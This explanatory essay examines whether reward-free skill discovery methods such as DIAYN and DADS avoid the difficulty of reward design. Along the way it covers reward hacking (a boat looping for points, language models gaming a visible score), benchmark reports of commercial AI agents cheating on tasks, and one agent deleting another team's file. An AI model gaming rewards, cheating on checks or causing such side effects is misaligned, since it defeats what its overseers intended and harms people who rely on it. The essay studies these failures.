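# Learning skills without a reward function: does it avoid the difficulty of specifying what an agent should do?

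## Why would anyone train an agent without a reward?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to do things such as steer a simulated robot, play a video game or write code. As the agent acts, it receives numbers called rewards, and training adjusts its behaviour to maximise their total. Somebody has to write the rule that produces these numbers, and it is surprisingly hard to write one that leads to the behaviour they intended.

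In reward-free skill discovery, an agent trains for a while without a task or a reward function. Training pushes it to learn many behaviours that an observer could tell apart, such as running forwards, running backwards and flipping over. Karol Gregor and colleagues tried a version of this in 2016, called Variational Intrinsic Control, on gridworlds, which are toy environments made of square cells. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018) applied the idea to more complex settings, such as simulated robots, in *Diversity is All You Need* (DIAYN). One reason they proposed their method was that rewards are difficult to design. Whether DIAYN avoids that difficulty depends on what the difficulty is, and explaining it requires some terminology.

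### States, policies and rewards

The standard model of an agent in its surroundings is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), which the DIAYN team cited on the difficulty of rewards, defines an MDP by five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function that assigns a number to every state, and a horizon, which is the number of steps in an episode. A policy gives the probability of each action for each state and time step, and the optimal policy has the largest expected sum of rewards. An MDP without its reward function is a *world model*, which describes what can happen but not what should happen.

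Where an episode has no fixed end, researchers usually discount, so that a reward *t* steps ahead counts for only γ^t of its value, with γ a little below 1. This gives a compact way to describe a policy. Its state occupancy is the share of discounted time it spends in each state:

$$\rho_\pi(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s)$$

A policy's expected discounted reward is then the sum over states of occupancy times reward, divided by (1−γ). A robot that spends 80% of its time on dirt, worth 1, and 20% on grass, worth −1, averages a reward of 0.6 per step. If the reward depends only on the state, two policies with the same occupancy earn the same total, even if they behave differently from moment to moment.

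### The reward as written and the reward as meant

The true reward is the function that would correctly score behaviour by what the designer wants, and usually nobody has written it down. The proxy reward is the function the agent gets. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a designer who picks a proxy with a particular world model in mind, hoping that an agent that maximises the proxy in that model will also do well by the true reward.

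Sometimes a person can write down something close to the true reward, but an agent can't learn from it. Booth, Knox and colleagues point out that a faithful measure of success is often sparse: 1 if the robot completes the task, 0 otherwise. An agent that starts out moving at random may never receive the 1. So experts substitute a dense reward, which gives the agent feedback before it finishes the task, and they design it by ad hoc trial and error. Any such proxy may reward behavior that the true reward would not.

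A reward can differ from what its designer wants because it leaves something out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine an engineer, Alice, whose robot must reach a target across dirt and grass. She rewards fast progress and penalises grass. The robot then meets lava, which Alice never considered. Her terrain classifier gives meaningless output for it, and the robot drives in. This is a negative side effect, meaning harm done because the reward left out something that mattered. King Midas made the same mistake when he wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and forgot to exempt his food and his family.

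The other classic failure is reward hacking, in which the agent scores well on the proxy in a way that defeats the proxy's purpose. A vacuum cleaner rewarded for collecting dust can eject the dust and collect it again. The best-known real case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), in which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe training an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game where players score by hitting targets along the course. They had assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. The agent instead found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent scored on average 20% higher than human players.

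DeepMind (2020) explains that the boat's targets worked as a shaping reward, an intermediate reward meant to make learning easier. Shaping rewards can change which policy is optimal unless they are potential-based. A potential-based reward assigns a number to every state and rewards the agent for the (suitably discounted) change in that number, so a loop back to the starting state adds nothing overall. The boat's targets did not meet this condition, because they gave the agent more reward on every circuit.

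There is a limit to how well careful design can prevent a proxy reward from being exploited. Call a proxy and a true reward a hackable pair if some change of policy raises the proxy while lowering the true reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, a 2022 conference paper, shows that when all policies are allowed, including randomised ones, every pair is hackable unless one of the rewards is constant or the two rank all policies identically. The result follows from the fact that expected reward is linear in how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. Each reward therefore defines a direction in the space of visit counts. If the two directions differ, some small step raises one reward and lowers the other, and randomised policies make small steps possible in every feasible direction.

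The theorem shows only that some change of policy would raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. Training may never find such a change, and for finite sets of policies, non-trivial unhackable pairs of reward functions always exist. The exception for constant rewards still matters here, because a constant reward is effectively the same as no reward.

### Is this still a problem?

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, rebuilt a toy boat race on a small grid and let language models play it as text. A model earns visible points for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, while a hidden score, which it never receives, measures real progress round the track. When they trained models of 7 and 14 billion parameters on the visible points, both settled into stepping on and off a single arrow. The visible score rose to about 22 and the hidden one ended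 near 0. Another model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, drove proper laps without any training on the task and collected 24 visible points and 48 hidden ones. The visible score was therefore nearly the same for good driving as for none. Before training, the small models did badly on both scores and showed no such gap, which is fair evidence that training on the visible points caused it. Çağatan and Zhao attribute the failure to exploration, because the models found the loop at once and never sampled a full lap.

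In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which tests commercial AI agents. One of its benchmarks measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the highest rate, 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The individual figures are rough. For Claude Opus 5.5, which cheated in 4.1% of runs, the confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between the highest and lowest rates is far too wide for noise to explain. Faisal also describes an agent that was assigned to free space in a shared cache and deleted a large file another team was still using, which is closer to what used to be called a negative side effect.

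*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that every model the institute analysed in its cybersecurity tests tried to cheat at least some of the time, with no clear trend by capability. The institute suspects that the details of training matter more than ability. Gray Swan also points to training in an explanation reproduced in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, which says that a model rewarded for passing a check can learn to pass it without doing the work. The low scores at the top of the table suggest that developers can greatly reduce the rate of cheating, but not that anyone has learned to write proxies that models can't exploit.

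### What DIAYN offered instead

Eysenbach and colleagues begin by observing that animals explore and learn useful abilities without anyone scoring them, then later use those abilities for particular goals. They give practical reasons for wanting machines to do the same, some of which concern learning speed. When rewards are sparse, an agent that already has a range of behaviours is more likely to find a reward. A long task also requires fewer decisions if the agent can string together whole behaviours instead of single movements.

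The other reasons concern people. Running a simulated robot costs almost nothing, but a person may have to judge each result. A written reward function removes the need for that judgment, but someone has to design it, and "Diversity Is All You Need" cites Hadfield-Menell and colleagues on that difficulty. Finally, it is hard to know which tasks an agent should be able to learn in an unfamiliar environment. The paper claims only that skill discovery "partially answers this question". That seems right, because a list of what the agent can do there helps a person choose tasks for it, but the person still has to choose.

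A skill, in this line of work, is a policy with a dial. The policy takes an extra input *z*, which stays fixed for the whole episode, and each setting of *z* gives one consistent way of behaving. To make the settings differ, DIAYN relies on a measure from information theory. The entropy of a variable is the amount of uncertainty in it,

$$\mathcal{H}[Z] = -\sum_z p(z)\log_2 p(z)$$

which for two equally likely skills comes to 1 bit, the uncertainty of a coin toss. The mutual information between skill and state,

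$$I(S;Z) = \mathcal{H}[Z] - \mathcal{H}[Z\mid S]$$

is how much of that uncertainty disappears, on average, for an observer who sees one of the states the agent visits.

For example, an agent might have two equally likely skills in a row of three rooms. One skill spends half its time in the left room and half in the middle, and the other splits its time equally between the right room and the middle. Half the time, an observer finds the agent in an end room and knows which skill is running, so no uncertainty remains. The other half, the agent is in the middle room, where either skill is equally likely, so 1 bit of uncertainty remains. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits, so the mutual information is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 bits. It rises to 1 bit, the maximum for two skills, if both learn to avoid the middle room, and falls to 0 if both wander evenly through all three rooms. Eysenbach and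 colleagues work out the best case for two skills that divide a square grid into halves and get log 2, which is about 0.69 in natural-logarithm units, or 1 bit.

This sum does not depend on what the rooms contain. If the right-hand room is on fire, the two skills that avoid the middle still score 1 bit. This makes the objective task-agnostic, but it is also a reason to treat its promised benefits with some care.

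### Three ways to read the promise

DIAYN learns skills without a reward function, but it still maximises a pseudo-reward that it computes itself, which is high when a state reveals which skill the agent is using. Eysenbach and colleagues write that doing without a reward function "avoids the difficult problem of reward design". The strongest interpretation of this is that with no reward there is nothing to misspecify. The hackability theorem gives that claim some support, since a constant reward is the one proxy that no policy can exploit, but DIAYN's pseudo-reward is not constant. The claim therefore depends on whether the pseudo-reward is free of the designer's judgement about what matters, and on whether an agent can harm people's interests while maximising a number that was never meant to represent those interests.

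A more moderate reading is that *people choose among behaviours instead of writing a function*. Near the end of the paper, Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that DIAYN might learn from human preferences more efficiently "by having humans select among learned skills". But when they needed to pick a skill for a benchmark task, they took the one that scored highest on the benchmark's reward function. (They call that function the "true task reward", though in the sense used here it is a proxy, like any benchmark's reward.) The idea is still attractive because people often recognise what they can't define. Rewards that elicit running, hopping or flipping are hard to craft, as they note, but anyone can point to a clip of a robot doing a flip. Anyone who saw the burning boat could have rejected its behaviour, and OpenAI similarly said in 2016 that a very small amount of human feedback might have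 stopped the circling.

However, picking one skill from a menu of 50 conveys at most log₂ 50, or about 5.6, bits of information, and it cannot specify a behaviour that isn't on the menu. If every skill tramples the flower bed, the person choosing cannot indicate that the flowers should be spared. Much therefore depends on whether the skills differ in the ways people care about, and on whether a short clip shows those differences.

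The most cautious reading is that *skills only prepare the agent to learn a later task faster*. Eysenbach and colleagues set up their method this way, with an unsupervised stage followed by a supervised one in which the agent maximises a task reward. Practising first helps when the reward is hard to evaluate and practice is easy, and their comparisons don't count the practice. However, someone still has to write the task reward for the second stage. Faster learning is also not obviously a safeguard when the reward is wrong. An agent that could already hold a tight circle when it started CoastRunners might have learned sooner to circle the lagoon for points instead of finishing the race.

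## How can an agent learn skills with no task reward?

DIAYN trains two neural networks together. The policy chooses actions given the current state and the skill code *z*. The discriminator estimates from a state which skill the agent was using when it got there. The agent gets more pseudo-reward when the discriminator assigns a higher probability to the right skill, so it learns to go to places, or hold postures, that its other skills don't lead to.

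### The objective

Eysenbach and colleagues start from three requirements. Each skill should determine which states the agent visits. An observer should be able to tell skills apart by those states and not by the actions, because many actions leave no visible trace. (Nobody watching a robot arm hold a cup can tell how hard it grips, as long as the cup doesn't move.) And each skill should act as randomly as it can while remaining recognisable. Writing *S* for the state, *A* for the action and *Z* for the skill, they maximise

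$$\mathcal{F} = I(S;Z) + \mathcal{H}[A\mid S] - I(A;Z\mid S)$$

Here I(S;Z) is the mutual information between skill and state, as in the three-room example. H[A|S] is the uncertainty about the next action for someone who knows the state but not the skill. I(A;Z|S) is how much an action reveals about the skill beyond what the state reveals. Subtracting this term discourages skills that differ only in their actions.

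The formula becomes simpler once the two mutual informations are written out as differences of entropies:

$$\mathcal{F} = \big(\mathcal{H}[Z]-\mathcal{H}[Z\mid S]\big) + \mathcal{H}[A\mid S] - \big(\mathcal{H}[A\mid S]-\mathcal{H}[A\mid S,Z]\big)$$

$$\mathcal{F} = \mathcal{H}[Z] - \mathcal{H}[Z\mid S] + \mathcal{H}[A\mid S,Z]$$

H[Z] is the uncertainty about which skill the agent will draw. DIAYN draws every skill with equal probability, which holds H[Z] at its maximum, log *N* for *N* skills. Training then only has to make the skill easy to infer from the state (a low H[Z|S]) and keep each skill's actions random (a high H[A|S,Z]).

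Encouraging skills to act randomly is meant to push them apart. A skill with random actions drifts, and if it operates close to another skill's states, it will drift into them and become hard to identify. Skills can therefore be both random and identifiable only if they keep well away from each other. Eysenbach and colleagues settled on a weight of 0.1 for the randomness term. When they varied this weight for a point moving in a box, a small weight gave skills that travelled far in different directions but left much of the box unvisited. A larger weight spread the skills over more of the box, and an even larger one made them hard to tell apart.

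### From the objective to a pseudo-reward

Nobody can compute H[Z|S] exactly for a robot, because it depends on p(z|s), the true probability of each skill given each state, and finding that would mean adding up everything that every skill does. The discriminator's estimate, q(z|s), takes its place. On average this substitution can only err in one direction:

$$\mathbb{E}[\log p(z\mid s)] - \mathbb{E}[\log q(z\mid s)] = \mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid s)\big)\big] \ge 0$$

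The quantity on the right, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is never negative. So the version with the discriminator is a lower bound on the real objective:

$$\mathcal{F} \ge \mathcal{G} = \mathcal{H}[A\mid S,Z] + \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(z\mid s) - \log p(z)\big]$$

Training the policy raises this bound, and training the discriminator brings it closer to the true value. The expression inside the last brackets is the pseudo-reward, which the agent collects at every step:

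$$r_z(s) = \log q(z\mid s) - \log p(z)$$

With two equally likely skills, p(z) is 0.5, and the pseudo-reward depends on the discriminator's confidence in the right skill as follows.

| Probability given to the right skill | Pseudo-reward (natural log) | Same, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 1 |

The pseudo-reward is zero when the discriminator gives each of the two skills a probability of 0.5, and negative when it favors the wrong one. If it gives the right skill a probability of only 0.1, the pseudo-reward is −1.61 nats. With a perfect discriminator, the agent in the three-room example would receive a pseudo-reward of 1 bit per step in the end rooms and zero in the middle one. Its average would be 0.5 bits per step, which equals the mutual information.

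The table also shows that an agent earns 85% of the maximum reward per step once it raises the discriminator's probability for the correct skill from 0.5 to 0.9. After that, it gains very little by making its two skills more different, even if a person would consider them nearly the same.

The −log p(z) part is a constant, since all skills are equally likely, but it affects how long the agent tries to make an episode last. Without it, the pseudo-reward would be log q(z|s), which is never above zero, so the agent would do best by ending the episode as soon as possible. Adding the constant makes the pseudo-reward positive whenever the discriminator does better than chance, which encourages the agent to avoid falling in environments where a fall ends the episode. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest removing it for tasks such as mountain car, in which an underpowered car has to get up a hill and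 a quick finish is desirable. Someone therefore still has to decide whether long episodes are good.

### The training loop

Training repeats these steps:

1. Draw a skill *z* at random and keep it for the whole episode.
2. Let the policy choose an action from the current state and *z*, and observe the next state.
3. Compute the pseudo-reward from the probability that the discriminator gives to *z* in that state.
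4. Update the policy to collect more pseudo-reward. DIAYN uses soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm that already rewards random actions and so takes care of H[A|S,Z].
5. Update the discriminator as an ordinary classifier, with the state as its input and *z* as the correct answer.

At first the skills behave almost identically, and the discriminator does little better than chance. Suppose skill 7 happens to drift left slightly more often than the others. The discriminator learns this pattern, so the policy earns more reward for reaching states on the left under skill 7 and goes left more consistently. The match between skill 7 and "left" isn't set in advance, and another run may attach that behaviour to a different number.

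The policy and the discriminator both benefit when the skill is easy to identify, which makes training a cooperative game. Eysenbach and colleagues contrast this with methods in which two networks compete, which tend to be less stable. They report that changing the random seed made no noticeable difference to the skills. They don't guarantee that training converges, but they point out that standard deep reinforcement learning has no such guarantee either.

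### What the best solution looks like

In a small enough world, the skills that maximise the objective can be worked out. One example is an *N* × *N* grid where an agent with two skills can move up, down, left or right. If one skill wanders evenly over the top half and the other over the bottom half, the state always reveals the skill, which gives the maximum of log 2 mentioned earlier. The main text of the DIAYN paper calls such an even split the "unique optimum", but its appendix notes that splitting the grid into left and right halves works just as well.

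Leaving out the randomness term, H[A|S,Z], allows many more solutions. Two skills that each stay still in a different corner can be told apart perfectly, so they also score log 2. Only the randomness term favours the wandering pair, because a skill can choose freely among four directions in the middle of its territory, whereas a skill that stays in a corner has to keep pushing against one of two walls. On an 8 by 8 grid, with the experiments' weight of 0.1 on this term, the wandering pair scores about 0.82 and the stationary pair about 0.76, a small difference given that each wandering skill explores half the grid.

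The randomness term also affects where the boundary goes. A skill at the edge of its territory can't move in every direction without crossing over, so it has to act less randomly there. Eysenbach and colleagues calculate that this puts the even split's score at most log(4)/2N below a perfect score, a gap that shrinks as the grid grows. DIAYN therefore favours short boundaries. In a building with two rooms joined by a narrow door, the shortest boundary is at the door, which gives each skill one room, as a person might also choose to do.

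Skills that are easy to tell apart don't necessarily explore well. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) compare policies by whether the experience from one could be used to simulate the experience from another. For DIAYN, they build a world with five states and one unknown fact about how it works. One action at the start reveals the fact, and the alternatives reveal nothing about it. They prove that every set of skills that maximises DIAYN's exact objective looks up the fact at most half the time, although the agent could look it up every time. Roughly, this happens because DIAYN rewards information about which skill is running, and an agent can supply plenty of that without learning anything about its surroundings. Poor training can't explain the failure, because the proof is about the optimum itself. But the example is tiny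 and they built it for this purpose, so it doesn't show how often the failure happens in a robot simulator.

### How DIAYN differs from Variational Intrinsic Control

*Variational Intrinsic Control* (VIC; Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) had already used the same difference of logarithms as DIAYN's pseudo-reward to measure and increase an agent's empowerment, the influence its actions have over its future states. VIC's agent picks a skill (an "option"), follows it until the option ends, and receives a pseudo-reward according to how well a learned model can infer the option from where the agent ended up. In one test, on a grid where random pushes disturbed a fifth of its moves, the agent learned 30 options that finished in different parts of the grid.

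Gregor and colleagues reported that this version of their method worked with simple linear models and a small number of options. With neural networks, it failed unless they alternated between learning the policy and learning the pseudo-reward, keeping one fixed while the other changed. It was also bad at reaching new places. When the agent arrives somewhere unfamiliar, the inference model hasn't yet learned which option leads there, so it probably predicts the wrong option and the agent gets a low reward. *Intrinsically motivated option learning* (2022), a comparison of such methods, likewise finds that this part of the reward discourages exploration. DIAYN's pseudo-reward contains the same term, so any exploration has to come from the randomness of its policies.

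Eysenbach and colleagues made three changes to VIC. Their discriminator uses every state rather than only the last one, so the agent gets feedback throughout the episode. They also reward the agent for acting randomly. Finally, they fix the probabilities with which the agent draws its skills, whereas in VIC's algorithm these can shift towards the options that get the most reward.

Eysenbach and colleagues argue that learning p(z), the probability of drawing each skill, leads to a "Matthew effect", a sociologist's term for how those who have more tend to receive more. To test this, they modified DIAYN so that it learned p(z). The best choice makes each skill's probability proportional to e^ℓ, where ℓ is the average log-probability that the discriminator gives to that skill while the agent is running it. If the discriminator recognises one skill with probability 0.9 and another with probability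 0.5, the agent will draw the first about 64% of the time and the second about 36%. The weaker skill then gets less practice, so it falls further behind and the agent draws it even less. They tracked the effective number of skills, e^H[Z], which equals 50 when the agent draws 50 skills equally often. It fell by roughly a factor of ten when the agent learned p(z).

This is good evidence for fixing the probabilities, but not really evidence that DIAYN does better than VIC as Gregor and colleagues ran it. *Variational Option Discovery Algorithms* (Achiam, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) points out that VIC's inventors also proposed a fixed distribution and used one in their experiments. Achiam and colleagues tested both methods on several simulated robots, with the same learning algorithm and 64 equally likely skills. The two produced similar ranges of behaviour. DIAYN learned faster, which they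 attribute to its more frequent rewards, but it was also more prone to learn skills that go to one state and stay there. They warn that their results aren't definitive, since there are many ways to set up these algorithms and judging the behaviours is partly subjective. Still, DIAYN's tendency to stay in one state makes sense, because an agent rewarded at every step for being recognisable does well to reach a recognisable state quickly and remain in it.

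### What the agents learned

Eysenbach and colleagues first tested an agent that is a point in a box, starting at the centre and free to move in any direction. It learned six skills, which spread out towards different parts of the box. In a variant, the agent starts in a hallway that opens into a large room, and every skill has to go through the hallway before it can do anything distinctive. The agent learned skills that do this, even though they earn low pseudo-reward until they reach the room. Skills can therefore share part of their route, although the discriminator classifies one state at a time.

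They then used three standard simulated robots. The half-cheetah is a flat, two-legged runner, the hopper has one leg, and the ant has four legs and a state described by 111 numbers. The half-cheetah learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, do flips and fall over. The hopper learned to balance, hop in both directions and dive. The ant learned to jump and to walk along many kinds of curves, but it did not learn to walk in a straight line.

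Eysenbach and colleagues compared these skills with ordinary training by scoring them afterwards on the benchmarks' own reward functions, which mostly reward forward movement. Some half-cheetah and hopper skills did well. But the better hopper skills included some that merely stood for the whole episode, which was enough to score at least 1,000. Algorithms trained directly on the benchmark reward typically score 1,000 to 3,000. The ant's benchmark also gives a bonus for survival, so an ant that does nothing scores about 1,000. None of the learned skills beat that, because walking in curves uses energy and doesn't get the ant very far forward.

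DIAYN can learn a skill that solves a benchmark without training on the benchmark's reward, but the researchers still needed that reward to find the skill.

It is also unclear how much of the movement comes from DIAYN itself. In the original hopper environment, the episode ends when the robot falls over. In *Can we hop in general?*, Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024) ran DIAYN on another popular version of the hopper, in which episodes continue after a fall. DIAYN learned 20 skills, and in the ones they show, the robot goes straight into a particular contorted pose and stays there. Their explanation is that the discriminator can easily tell static poses apart, so the objective doesn't require motion. Under the original rules, falling would have ended the episode and cut off the pseudo-reward. The two hoppers also differ by a joint, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rule.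 But Voelcker and colleagues seem right that the skills depend on the environment as much as on the algorithm.

The same thing happened with a much more modern robot. In *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning*, Cui, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained 100 skills for a simulated Unitree A1, a four-legged robot with 12 joints. When they gave a single DIAYN-style discriminator all the motion data, including the position of every joint, the reward rose faster than in any other version they tried. Yet in most of the skills the robot just stood still in different poses, and the skills covered only 22% of the range of speeds and orientations that the team measured. Cui's team calls this reward hacking, though the agent did earn the pseudo-reward as it was defined. The researchers had hoped that distinct skills would involve moving about, but they hadn't written that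 into the reward. Splitting the motion data among three discriminators raised the coverage to 59%, and those skills also worked on the physical robot.

### Putting the skills to use

Eysenbach and colleagues tested three ways to use the skills. The simplest was to start ordinary training from a skill. For each of the three robots, they copied the networks of the best-scoring skill into a new agent and continued training with the benchmark's reward. Across five random seeds, this agent learned faster on all three benchmarks than an agent with the same architecture that started from random weights.

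This advantage combines the effects of practice and selection, because the researchers used the task reward to choose the best of the many skills the agent had practised. Starting another agent from a randomly chosen skill would have helped to separate the two effects. The ant is perhaps the most persuasive evidence that practice itself helps. Its best skill scored no higher than standing still, so selection can't have supplied a ready-made solution, yet starting from that skill sped up learning. Presumably the agent had learned something about controlling four legs.

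The skills can also be combined to perform longer tasks. A second policy, the meta-controller, picks a new skill after a fixed number of steps and learns from the task reward which skill to choose when. Eysenbach and colleagues gave the half-cheetah a track with a 25-centimetre hurdle every three metres, and the meta-controller chose a new skill every 10 steps. The ant had to visit the corners of a four-metre square in a set order, with a new skill every 100 steps. It received one point for coming within half a metre of the correct next corner, up to five points in total, and no reward otherwise. Learning with DIAYN's skills outperformed three established algorithms on both tasks, including VIME, which was designed specifically for exploration. The ant did better still when the discriminator received only the position of its body, a restriction that draws on a person's knowledge of the task.

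Later attempts were less encouraging. Sharma, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills*, set the ant to walk to goals that could be more than ten metres away. They restricted DIAYN's discriminator to the ant's position in the same way, but the meta-controller couldn't combine the resulting skills to reach the goals, because the same skill led the ant along quite different paths each time it was run. Achiam and colleagues tested their own related method, which infers the skill from a whole trajectory, in an ant maze. Even with a particularly good set of skills, the agent learned no faster than one that started from scratch.

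In the last application, a person supplies a demonstration and the agent looks for the skill that best reproduces it. The demonstration consists only of states, *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, with no record of the actions. The discriminator then picks the skill that was most likely to have produced them:

$$\hat z = \arg\max_z \prod_{t} q(z\mid s_t)$$

No further training is needed, because the agent evaluates this formula for every skill and runs the one that scores best. Eysenbach and colleagues gave the half-cheetah four demonstrations to imitate. It stood upright, flipped and fell on its face, but it could not do a handstand, presumably because it had not learned a skill for one.

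"Diversity Is All You Need" also reports 600 imitation tests on simpler control problems. An agent with 50 skills imitated the demonstrations more closely than one with 5, and holding the skill probabilities fixed also helped. The discriminator's score predicted how close the imitation would be, so a user could decline to run a skill with a low score. However, the demonstrations all came from other runs of DIAYN, so they showed the kind of behaviour that DIAYN is likely to learn. Human demonstrations might be much harder to imitate.

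### Skills with predictable results

The variance problem led Sharma's team to a different method, Dynamics-Aware Discovery of Skills (DADS). DIAYN's discriminator works backwards, from a state to the skill that produced it. DADS instead trains a model that works forwards, from the current state *s* and the skill *z* to the next state *s′*. *Can a MISL Fly?* (2024) describes the two as reverse and forward bounds on mutual information. For DADS, the quantity to maximise is

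$$I(s';z\mid s) = \mathcal{H}(s'\mid s) - \mathcal{H}(s'\mid s,z)$$

It is high when the next state is hard to predict for someone who doesn't know the skill and easy to predict for someone who does. The pseudo-reward compares the model's prediction for the running skill with its average prediction for *L* skills drawn at random:

$$r_z(s,s') = \log \frac{q(s'\mid s,z)}{\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} q(s'\mid s,z_i)}$$

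If the model assigned the step that occurred a probability of 0.8 under the running skill and 0.2 on average under the others, the agent's reward is log 4, or about 1.39. If all the skills would have led to the same place, the reward is zero, however predictable the step was.

DADS produced much more consistent ant skills than DIAYN, and the same kind of meta-controller that had failed with DIAYN's skills succeeded with those from DADS. Given a task reward, a planner can also use the forward model to simulate sequences of skills, run the first skill of the best sequence, and plan again, without further training. The ant reached its goals more successfully this way than with a leading method that builds a general model of the robot's movements, even when that method had practised on the test goals.

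But rewarding predictability discourages some behaviours. DADS rarely rewards the half-cheetah for flipping, because it's hard to predict how it will land. The objective therefore suits someone who wants a robot to get from one place to another better than someone who wants it to flip, even though it mentions neither task.

DADS was also one of the first of these methods to train on physical robots. In *Emergent Real-World Robotic Skills via Unsupervised Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Sharma, Ahn and colleagues (2020) trained D'Kitty, a small four-legged robot with 12 joints, in a walled area four metres square. Training took about 20 hours over three days, and some 300,000 steps. In the first hour the robot mostly learned to stay upright. It developed a regular gait after five or six hours, and by about the sixteenth it could walk reliably in several directions. In 20 trials with randomly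 chosen skills, it covered an average of about two metres in ten seconds and fell once.

Nobody wrote a reward for walking, but people helped in other ways. They let the model predict only the robot's horizontal position, so skills could be distinguished only by how the robot travelled, and they ended an episode whenever it tilted by more than about 25 degrees. They also put it back on its feet, tightened its screws and sometimes replaced its motors. Cathomen, Mittal and colleagues later trained a larger four-legged robot in simulation and then ran its skills on the real machine. In *Divide, Discover, Deploy* (2025), they judge the D'Kitty skills to be relatively simple and marred by unwanted movements. Their method still uses DIAYN for features with a limited range, such as the robot's orientation, but uses a newer method, METRA, for its position on the ground. It also adds a hand-written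 reward for a stable posture and penalties for straining the joints because, they explain, a pseudo-reward for diversity gives no feedback on whether a movement is safe for the hardware.

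## Is a reward-free objective free of the designer's choices?

An agent trained with DIAYN learns whatever behaviour collects the most pseudo-reward, and that behaviour can be useless. Eysenbach and colleagues point out that a slight difference between states is enough to make two skills distinguishable, even if nobody would call the skills diverse, and they included the randomness term to push skills further apart.

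A reward-free objective doesn't always get a robot to move around. Klemsdal, Herland and Murad (2021), in *Learning Task Agnostic Skills with Data-driven Guidance*, ran DIAYN on the half-cheetah and found that many skills held the robot in a fixed pose, shaking slightly, while few moved it anywhere. The discriminator could still tell six of these fixed-pose skills apart with over 90% accuracy, so they succeeded by the only measure the agent had. Voelcker and colleagues' hopper and Cui and colleagues' Unitree A1 also settled into static poses.

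### Why a tiny difference counts as much as a large one

Part of the trouble lies in mutual information itself. Written out in full, it is

$$I(S;Z) = \sum_{s,z} p(s,z)\,\log\frac{p(s,z)}{p(s)\,p(z)}$$

where p(s,z) is the probability that the agent is running skill *z* and is in state *s*. The formula contains only probabilities. Nothing in it measures how far one state is from another.

Suppose someone renames every state, so that *s* becomes *g(s)*, and never gives two states the same name. The agent still visits each state exactly as often as before, so p(g(s),z) = p(s,z) and p(g(s)) = p(s). Every term in the sum keeps its value, and therefore

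$$I(g(S);Z) = I(S;Z)$$

The same is true of continuous quantities such as position. Stretching the scale lowers the probability densities p(s,z) and p(s) by the same factor, which cancels in the fraction.

Suppose a robot on a track has two equally likely skills, one that keeps it within the first millimetre and one that keeps it within the second. Its position always reveals the skill, so the mutual information between them is 1 bit. If we multiply every position by a million, the skills occupy neighbouring kilometres, but the mutual information is still 1 bit. The score also stays the same if we relabel the states without regard to what people care about, for example by swapping every state in which a vase is whole with the matching state in which it is broken.

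Real discriminators are less precise than this. Sensor noise can hide a difference of a millimetre, and a neural network usually learns large differences more easily than small ones. But simulators report joint angles exactly, and a robot has so many joints that it can easily find a different pose for each skill.

Lintunen (2025) explains in *VendiRL* that a very flexible discriminator can overfit to the nearly random skills at the start of training, drawing jagged boundaries between them, and the agent may then settle for those skills. One remedy is to limit how sharply the discriminator's output can change as the state changes. This helps, but it requires a way to measure distance between states, which mutual information leaves out.

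### Why familiar states pay more than new ones

The agent could still learn interesting skills if it happened to explore widely, but DIAYN's pseudo-reward, like VIC's, discourages this. In *Explore, Discover and Learn*, Campos, Trott and colleagues (2020) analyse an agent with *N* equally likely skills, assuming that it estimates every probability perfectly from its experience. Its pseudo-reward can reach log *N* in a familiar state but is 0 in a state that no skill has visited.

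Under DIAYN's pseudo-reward, if only one skill ever visits a state, the discriminator gives that skill a probability of 1, and the agent receives log 1 − log(1/N) = log N. In a new state, the discriminator has no data, so its best prediction is 1/N for every skill, and the agent receives log(1/N) − log(1/N) = 0. With 50 skills, the agent therefore loses about 3.9 per step when it leaves a state that only its current skill visits for one it has never seen. Campos and colleagues reach the same conclusion for DADS-type rewards, which are based on predicting states from skills.

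Campos and colleagues then trained both types of agent in a maze with narrow passages. Most of the skills went to different parts of the starting room. Together, the skills reached no further than a policy with random weights, so training had only sorted the agent's existing behaviour into categories. They removed DIAYN's randomness term for this test, so the experiment is better evidence about mutual information than about the original DIAYN.

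Explore, Discover and Learn (EDL) keeps mutual information but separates exploring from learning skills. It begins with a fixed distribution over the states that the skills should cover. It then uses a variational autoencoder to assign a code to each region of those states. This is a neural network that compresses data into short codes and reconstructs the data from them. The agent then learns to reach the states that belong to each code. Its skills spread much further through the maze.

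But someone has to supply the distribution. Campos and colleagues see this as an advantage because it lets users decide which behaviours the agent should learn. When there is no prior knowledge, they recommend a uniform distribution, but what is uniform depends on how the designer describes the states. For example, a uniform distribution over speed is not uniform over kinetic energy, because energy grows with the square of speed.

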